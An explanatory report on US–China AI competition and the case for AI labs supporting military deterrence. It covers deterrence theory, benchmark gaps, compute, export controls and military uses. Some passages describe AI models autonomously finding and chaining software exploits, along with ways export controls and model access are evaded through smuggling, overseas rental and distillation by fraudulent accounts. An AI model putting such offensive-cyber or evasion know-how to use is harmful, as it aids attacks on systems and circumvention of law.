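# AI Competition Between the United States and China, and the Case for AI Companies Supporting Military Deterrence

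## The argument and the terms it uses

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) and to use it in their economies and armed forces. Private companies, rather than government laboratories, train the strongest models, and people disagree about what those companies should do for national defence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies must arm themselves with AI and that companies like his should help. Some critics doubt that an advantage in AI would decide a war, and others fear that pursuing that advantage will make cooperation with China harder. People who accept Amodei's argument still disagree about whether a company may limit what a military does with its models.

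### The competitors and the technology

The competition involves each country's government, armed forces and companies. The American forces answer to the Department of War (the Pentagon), as the US Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025. The American companies that matter most are frontier AI labs, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In China, the Communist Party controls both the government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the leading labs include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) describes the rivalry as a continuing contest for advantage, not a race with a finish line.

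Labs in both countries depend on compute, the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that they use to train and run AI models. Models have become more capable with more compute for over a decade, and Anthropic attributes most of the gains so far to it. A country's stock of chips also limits how many copies of a model its analysts, engineers and officers can use at once.

A general-purpose model is a single system that can converse, write software, do mathematics and plan. It can be useful in war without being designed for it. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), American security agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, for intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In software security, the civilian and military uses are almost the same, because someone who can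 find flaws in software can either fix them or use them to break in. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find such flaws and chain them together. Anthropic reports that the developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025.

In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think that general-purpose models may change the security landscape more than narrow systems such as image recognition, by speeding up scientific discovery, improving planning in a complex contest, and giving a clearer view of what an opponent is doing. Their precedents are mostly civilian inventions, such as the marine chronometer, which clockmakers developed for merchant navigation and which let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. They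 also describe a hypothetical case in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The US Navy's next missile submarines deter an attack because they are hard to find. By 2040, before the last of them had put to sea, the field would have made as much progress as it would otherwise make in a century, which is longer than the submarines' planned service life.

The case is an illustration, and Pruet and colleagues decline to forecast dates. None of the national security experts they interviewed felt able to predict the outcome. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them the effect on the military depends mainly on how well it absorbs the technology.

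### Six premises and a conclusion

The argument for support runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI will strongly affect military power.
2. China is close enough to match or overtake the United States.
3. A side without comparable AI could not defend itself against a side that has it.
4. Comparable or superior AI in democratic hands deters attack.
5. The capability that democracies need sits in private labs.
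6. No moral or practical cost outweighs helping.

Therefore, frontier AI labs should help their governments deter war.

The conclusion depends on all six premises. If the Pentagon could train equally good models itself, it would not need the labs. If the labs' help set off an arms race more dangerous than the weakness it fixed, they should stay out of it even if the other five premises were true. The first five are factual claims or forecasts, which evidence can support or undermine, while the last also requires a moral judgement.

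The argument depends heavily on the word "democratic". Without it, an engineer at a Chinese lab could follow the same steps with the countries swapped and conclude that Chinese labs should arm the PLA. Anyone who accepts the argument for only one side must add a reason for trusting that side with the weapons.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

*An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) traces the modern vocabulary of deterrence to the American scholar Glenn Snyder, who in 1960 described deterrence as the power to dissuade someone from acting against one's interests. *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* (Yamashita) explains that, for Snyder, deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence works on the enemy's capability to do harm.

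Deterrence by punishment means preventing an attack by threatening harm that outweighs the attacker's gain. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling compares it to jail, which, when meant to frighten people out of crime, succeeds if few of them have to go there. His military example is the American threat to destroy Soviet society in answer to a surprise attack. A hundred million deaths would not stop the attack itself, so the threat is useful only while the other side is still deciding whether to attack. The threatened punishment can also be non-nuclear. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, NATO could by the 1980s threaten deep strikes into Warsaw Pact countries to deter a conventional Soviet invasion.

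Deterrence by denial means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to fitting a parked car with an anti-theft device and leaving nothing valuable inside, which gives a thief a reason to try another car. Snyder had in mind military forces that can stop an invader from taking territory. A recent proposal for the US Air Force, which Rushby summarises, would use large numbers of small, cheap weapons to keep China from gaining and exploiting control of the air in an offensive. Schelling would call such measures defence, which he contrasts with deterrence, because he ties deterrence to the power to hurt. Later writers have mostly followed Snyder's wider usage.

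Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George a simple model of the attacker's decision. Deterrence is likely to succeed when the attacker believes that

p(C + R) > (1 − p)B

where p is the probability that the defender retaliates, C is the cost to the attacker, R is the damage the attacker risks, and B is the benefit of attacking. Rearranged, the condition is that p must exceed B/(B + C + R). If the losses would be nine times the gain, a probability of retaliation just above 10% is enough. If losses and gain are equal, it has to be above 50%.

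Nuclear punishment makes R enormous, but p tends to be low because a defender who retaliates invites the same in return. With denial, p is high because a country under invasion will very probably fight. R is smaller, though, and easier for the attacker to estimate. Denial also reduces B, because an attacker who expects to fail expects to gain little. Punishment and denial overlap in practice, and Snyder held that no absolutely sharp line separates them. For example, American troops on a European border could act as a tripwire that made the threat of retaliation more credible.

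The analyst Michael Mazarr, whose work Rushby reviews, considers denial the more reliable strategy. He also warns against judging it by the military balance alone, because deterrence depends on what a potential aggressor perceives, and a capability can't deter an aggressor who doesn't know about it or doesn't believe in it.

### Amodei's statement of the argument

Amodei's case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers of AI, contains all six premises, though he did not set them out as a numbered argument. By "powerful AI" he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. His claims about war are about AI of this kind and do not necessarily apply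 to weaker models.

Amodei illustrates the military potential of such AI with a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, controlled locally by powerful AI and coordinated by an even stronger one. He writes that this swarm might defeat any army in the world. He also expects AI to give strategic advice, as a "virtual Bismarck". In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compared AI's coming effect on policy to the effect of nuclear weapons on geopolitics. These are forecasts, and the evidence he cites from the war in Ukraine supports them only in part. The war is good evidence that drones matter, but he acknowledges that most of the drones there are not fully autonomous.

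Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to deter aggression, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances receive so little attention. This is a fair challenge to the drone swarm scenario, because a swarm needs factories as well as intelligence. Amodei's January essay offers only a partial answer, the further prediction that AI would speed up drone manufacturing.

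Amodei ranks China's AI capabilities just behind those of the United States and thinks no other country has a better chance of overtaking it. He also puts China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, so he sees it as close in models but not in chip manufacturing.

The essay depends most on the premise that a side without comparable AI could not defend itself. Amodei writes that if one country's military had powerful AI and no other country had an equivalent, the others would be outsmarted at every turn, as in a war between humans and mice. He considers the objection that countermeasures will appear, with drones to fight drones and better cyber defence to meet better attacks. He replies that these defences will be possible only with comparably powerful AI, because a defender without it could not match the attacker's drones in number or quality, or outwit its cyberattacks.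 The success of countermeasures would therefore depend on the balance of power in AI.

A country with nuclear weapons can threaten retaliation even without AI, but Amodei is not confident that this would deter an aggressor with powerful AI. Such AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. An aggressor might also rely on surveillance and propaganda, so that there was never a clear moment for a nuclear response, or bet that no government would use nuclear weapons against a drone swarm. Amodei concedes that none of this may be feasible but says the stakes are too high to take the chance. This precautionary argument is weaker than the comparison with mice suggests, because he has not shown that a nuclear power would be defenceless, only that he cannot rule it out.

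Comparable AI would be enough for the countermeasures to work, but Amodei wants democracies to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. The argument for going beyond parity depends on a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps design the next, so a leader may pull so far ahead that others struggle to catch up. A coalition of democracies with predominance in AI could then contain autocracies as well as defend itself. Containment is a larger aim than deterrence, and Bauschard asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic makes the explicit claim about deterrence. Its favourable scenario for 2028 includes an American advantage so large that it is "a powerful deterrent to aggression". In that scenario, Anthropic does not explain how the advantage would deter.

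Amodei includes AI companies in a list of dangers. They control large data centres, train the frontier models and have the most expertise in using them, so he wants the public to watch them closely. A government would want their help for the same reasons. He says Anthropic supplies intelligence and defence agencies in the United States and allied countries to defend democracies against autocracies.

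Amodei sees no alternative to arming democracies with AI, but he does not think it is safe. He compares democracies to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it. AI tools take few people to operate, so a government could use them against its own population without the cooperation of the many people that repression has usually required. He trusts democracies more than China because they normally have safeguards against such abuse, although he adds that in some of them the safeguards are eroding.

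There may also be diplomatic harm. In January, Amodei called substantially slowing the technology untenable. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted labs to improve their models more slowly, but still held that not building AI could simply leave it to authoritarian powers. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser took the September essay to imply that collaboration with China would buy time for safety. The adviser thought it unrealistic to expect Beijing to negotiate after Amodei had labelled China a "grave danger".

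Amodei has a stake in the matter. Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon, competes with Chinese labs, and campaigns for export controls that would restrict their access to chips. However, Amodei says the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms with links to the Chinese Communist Party.

### Support on any lawful terms, or within limits

The argument for support leaves open the terms on which a lab should help. It could mean that labs should let the armed forces use their models for any lawful purpose, or that labs should help within limits and may exclude some lawful uses in their contracts.

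In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon came to represent the two versions. Amodei reported in February that the Pentagon would deal only with companies that accept "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company received a letter on 4 March designating it a supply chain risk, a finding that its product endangers national security.

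Both versions share the same first five premises but differ over the harms of helping. Support on any lawful terms is justified only if the benefits of helping outweigh the harms across every use the law permits, including uses that become practical before legislators have considered them. Amodei gives the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those records into a picture of any person's life.

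Support within limits excludes the uses that its defenders think most harmful, which makes the premise about harms easier to accept. But the argument then requires that deterrence not depend on the excluded uses. Mass surveillance of Americans has little to do with stopping a Chinese attack. Autonomous weapons are a harder case. Amodei's leading example of how AI could win a war is the drone swarm, and he grants that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence. He objects that today's models are too unreliable and that proper safeguards do not yet exist, so this limit could lapse if those problems were solved. If an adversary fielded reliable swarms first, a company that still held to the limit would have to explain how its government could deter that adversary without swarms of its own.

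## What a lead in AI is and how large the American one is

Whether China is close enough to match or overtake the United States in AI depends on the measure. A country can lead in model capability (its best model can do more), compute (it has more computing power), adoption (its companies and agencies use AI more) or global distribution (other countries rely on its models and data centres). In 2026 the United States has far more compute than China, and its models are several months ahead. However, the best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and it is unclear which country leads in adoption.

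### How researchers calculate a gap in months

Researchers usually express the capability gap as time: how long ago was the best American model only as good as the best Chinese model is today? To answer, they first have to combine many tests into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), adapts a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

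p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The research group Epoch AI has a similar index. For each day, its researchers take the best Chinese model's score and measure the time since the leading American model was last no better, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American, and the gap averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

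The same gap in index points can correspond to different numbers of months. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed closed ones by eight points, or four months. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this is close to a comparison of the two countries. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace eight points would take seven months. The two estimates in months can differ because progress comes in jumps. Just after a big American release, the gap in points is wide, but the American model that China has already matched may be only a few months old.

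### Why the estimates differ

Developers' own tests tend to overstate their models' abilities. DeepSeek's results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the American frontier, whereas CAISI put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so a developer could not prepare for them. V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% in one public mathematics contest, but 44% to the OpenAI model's 78% in a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language. Similarly, the Beijing lab Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 in the private test.

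Some estimates express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the gap has "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the index's figure as 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% in October. These percentages mean little unless the reader knows the scale. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are three percentage points apart in the mathematics contest, but on CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 has roughly 13 times the odds of solving a given task.

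The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking at 40% lower cost. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was less than two months behind the US frontier on one index and about five months behind on another. The first index, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives more than half its weight to short coding problems and to agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The second, by Epoch AI, is broader, but Kimi K3's score on it was preliminary.

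| Chinese model | Comparable American models | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | GPT-5 | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, Epoch AI index | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |

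CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has reached similar figures for cyber capabilities. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes UK AISI as finding that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

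A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes 41 tasks in which a model had to exploit a known flaw in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code, the most serious outcome, in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

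All these figures measure past gaps. A government that wants to know how long an advantage will last needs to estimate the forward-looking gap, the time China will take to reach today's American frontier. scaling01 extended the trend on Epoch AI's index and estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its release. This forecast is based on a short data series and has a margin of several months either way. It also covers only released models, and labs may have stronger unreleased ones.

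The American lead in mid-2026 was about five to eight months on broad measures. It was smaller in some kinds of coding, and Chinese labs had been catching up in cyber capabilities.

### Compute

The American lead is much larger in compute. In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, and its Chinese rival Huawei. According to this analysis, Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow during this time if Nvidia's grew faster. Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

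The 4% figure leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the American chips that Chinese labs use, so it doesn't measure China's share of the world's compute. It is based on company plans, not counts of finished chips. Anthropic campaigns for the export controls that the figure supports.

Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train individual models show a large American advantage, though they cannot confirm Huawei's share. Grok 3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train. That is almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek-R1, which was released a month earlier and took about 4 × 10^24. Yet the two models scored about the same on Epoch AI's index, partly because R1 reasons at length before it answers, which uses compute when the model is run instead of in training. Still, a country with far less compute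 can stay close in capability, at least for a while. It is harder to make up for a shortage of chips when running many copies of a model at once.

### Adoption and global distribution

A country gains little from a better model if it doesn't use it. Anthropic warns that China could make up for slightly weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster, which is an aim of Beijing's "AI+" policy. Adoption has no standard measure comparable to the capability indexes, so comparisons rely on indirect evidence. According to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, the United States leads in private investment and the number of models it produces, while China leads in research publications and robots. Of these, only robots are a form of adoption, and they are a small part of it.

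Lower prices could help Chinese models spread. In five of seven tests, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than an American model of similar ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, but only $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the price gap with the cheaper American models is small.

China has a clear lead in supplying strong open-weight models, which a foreign company or government can adapt and run on its own computers. In July 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, were the only open-weight models to score at least 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, a common threshold for the frontier. The best open-weight model from outside China, made by Nvidia, scored 38. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found the Chinese models far cheaper than the leading American models, according to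 Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The number of people abroad who use these models is harder to establish, because anyone can run a downloaded copy without telling its developer. Anthropic says businesses use them less than the closed frontier models. It also said in May that Chinese labs seemed to be moving away from open releases, but GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were released openly within the next three months.

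### One race or several

*China is running multiple AI races*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, argues that constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities are pushing Chinese developers along "other axes of progress". On this view, the gap in months measures only one contest, and China could fall behind in it and still do well in cheap models, robots or the use of AI in factories.

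Anthropic also distinguishes several contests, and adds one for resilience, a country's ability to stay politically stable as AI changes its economy. But it considers model capability the most important, because it expects the best models to win customers at home and abroad. The disagreement is therefore about how much having the best model matters. A lead in capability may give a country the other leads too if new models can do valuable things that older ones cannot do at all, as in the cyber tests. It will not if most users are content with a cheaper model that is six months old.

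The word "race" is also misleading because it implies a finish line. Anthropic objects that there is none, although the same paper calls the contest "in large part a race for compute". Without a finish line, a country has to keep renewing its lead, and a rival that is behind has not lost. The objection is weaker if the feedback loop that Amodei describes makes the leader impossible to catch.

### Export controls and the ways around them

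The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and they struggle to make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. The controls limit China's compute first. They affect capability later and less directly, by leaving labs with fewer chips for experiments and training.

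Smuggling further narrows the gap in compute. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Anthropic also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. These charges and reports do not show how much of China's compute is smuggled.

A Chinese lab can also rent American chips in another country. Anthropic's paper cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The export rules covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

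The Commerce Department then issued a rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requiring licences to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute. If they are right, a leading Chinese lab depends heavily on American chips, which supports Anthropic's view that Huawei cannot yet replace them.

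### Distillation

Distillation narrows the gap in capability without adding any chips. A lab sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves it much of the work of learning to produce such answers on its own. Companies commonly use the technique on their own models, but American labs object when rivals use it on theirs. Anthropic says Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to do so.

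By May 2026 the White House had published a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill to address it. Some people in China also consider distillation important to the country's labs. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that calls it the "back door" the labs depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who said it spares them from investing in their own data pipelines.

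It is hard to tell how much distillation has helped Chinese labs. scaling01 found that they had improved faster than American labs on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, and listed possible causes that included distillation. scaling01 also noted that following is easier than leading, and that labs can train specifically for the skills a well-known index tests.

Better evidence comes from American labs' efforts to make distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but the release was delayed. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible, and that the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. This suggests that distillation matters to at least one leading lab. Distillation can help a lab stay close behind the leaders, but it is less useful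 for overtaking them, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from.

### Whether controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics worry that export controls will speed up the development of China's chip industry. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they have to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei the revenue and experience to improve. A shortage of chips also rewards labs that find ways to do more with fewer chips. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others three or four times its size.

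Anthropic replies that China was already seeking self-sufficiency. The Made in China 2025 strategy and the national chip fund began years before the controls, and Chinese chipmakers still cannot make enough advanced chips. Anthropic also argues that labs find more efficient algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. A lab with more chips should therefore find more improvements and gain more from each.

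Controls did not create China's ambition, but they may still have affected how quickly China pursues it. An order that Nvidia loses can go to Huawei, whatever Beijing had planned before. The disagreement is partly about timing. Controls can widen the gap for several years while Chinese factories learn, but then leave the United States with less influence over China's chip supply. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the next few years are decisive, as Anthropic believes, but it may not be if the contest lasts for decades.

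### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios, American policymakers have closed the loopholes in the chip controls and curbed distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the new American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policymakers have left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster. Huawei and Alibaba data centres running on older chips serve a growing part of the world economy.

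Anthropic says only that it "may be possible" to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Such a lead would be long by recent standards, as the largest gap Epoch AI measured was 14 months. The scenarios also leave out some plausible outcomes. Chinese labs might keep up through better algorithms or domestic chips even if Washington closes the loopholes, and American labs might pull ahead even if it doesn't, because they have more money.

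The restrictions of late 2026 are an early test of the first scenario. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers under pressure from both the new rule and the American labs' measures against distillation. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Even nine months would be only one month longer than the lag CAISI measured in the spring, and well short of the lead Anthropic hopes for. The reported delay at Z.ai fits Anthropic's reasoning, as do the longer gaps between releases that Moonshot expects if it loses its overseas compute, although a lab that releases models less often may improve more with each release.

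## How a lead in AI could become military power

A better AI model could strengthen a military in four main ways: finding and exploiting software flaws, analysing intelligence and planning operations, controlling uncrewed vehicles, and speeding up weapons research. The evidence is best for software flaws, where tests are public and detailed. Armed forces have also used frontier models for intelligence and planning in real operations, though it is hard to tell how much the models helped. Most claims about uncrewed vehicles and weapons research are still forecasts.

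### Finding and exploiting software flaws

To break into a computer system, an attacker needs a flaw in its software and an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the system do something its owner did not intend. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which the software's developers do not know about and so have not fixed. A military with a large supply of exploits could read an enemy's messages or disable its logistics.

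*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested its model. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked Mythos Preview, in essence, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy filtered out trivial findings. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and let an attacker crash machines over a network.

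Mythos Preview was also far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws into exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A lead in general capability can therefore produce a military capability even when developers aren't trying to build one.

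The British government's tests support Anthropic's account. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Kimi K3 later averaged 17. Mythos Preview failed in a simulation of an industrial control system, but a newer version solved it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system, which a military attacker would often face.

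The best-known military user of Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Department of War that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government systems. Most accounts of how the NSA uses the model come from anonymous sources. In April, twelve days after Anthropic announced the model, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited two people who said the NSA was using it, although it was unclear how. eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* relays a Bloomberg report that the model's speed in finding flaws had impressed the agency. The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive operations and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the newspaper's sources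 did not know whether those engineers were helping with active operations.

In June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an anonymous official said that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours during a test, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports a similar correction from a US official, who said Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The weaker account is more likely, since Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. It would show that the model helps the United States find weaknesses in its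 own systems, but there is no public evidence of what it has done to an enemy's.

The size of the advantage is also disputed. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the Trump administration that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They were asking the administration to lift restrictions on the models, so they had a reason to play down how unusual the models were. In the Chrome tests, the best American models did things that Kimi K3 could not.

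This kind of advantage also fades as owners install fixes that stop an exploit from working on their machines. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run, although attackers may benefit first. Even a successful cyberattack may achieve little militarily. Russia's NotPetya worm, launched against Ukraine in 2017, did not make Ukraine give in. The worm did $10 billion of damage around the world, according to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026).

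### Intelligence analysis and planning

Armed forces collect far more information than their analysts can examine. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Pentagon's main tool for this problem is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds.

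Maven combines data from many sources on one map, including 179 sources used by the US command for the Middle East in 2024. Narrow computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects, mark possible targets in images and video. An officer selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and the officer orders the strike. With a general-purpose model, users can also ask questions in ordinary language, and the model can find patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks and initially did this work in Maven.

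In US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The gain cannot have come from Claude, because Palantir did not announce that it was bringing Claude to classified networks until November 2024. Much of it probably came from computer vision and from having the data in one place. CSIS cites an anonymous intelligence official who said language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The source of the Maven gain matters for the argument that AI companies should support military deterrence, because the American lead over China is in frontier models and this gain, the best documented, does not depend on them.

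The first major operation of 2026 reported to involve a frontier model was the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the military had used Claude through Palantir. An anonymous senior official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about it in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic's spokesperson denied this and said only that Claude had many intelligence uses across the government. Neither account describes what Claude did, so the raid is evidence that the military had access to Claude, but not that Claude affected the outcome.

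Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began at the end of February. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, put the total at more than 5,500. In remarks quoted by DefenseScoop, Cooper said that AI tools were cutting work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He referred to "advanced AI tools" without naming a model.

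Dawn's *Musk’s Grok used to plot strikes against Iran, US govt reveals* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, testified under oath that Maven was using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* quotes him as saying that Maven had enabled strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That figure is for Maven as a whole, but Stanley also said Grok had "greatly increased" efficiency. The government filed the testimony to defend the power supply of an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress Grok's importance. The evidence for Claude's part in the war comes from press reports, which CSIS summarises.

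None of these statements separates AI's contribution from that of aircraft, munitions and preparation. CSIS describes 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before Maven. Cooper made a more modest comparison, calling the campaign nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, which American commanders carried out without Maven. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, points out that armed forces were using algorithms decades before the current boom.

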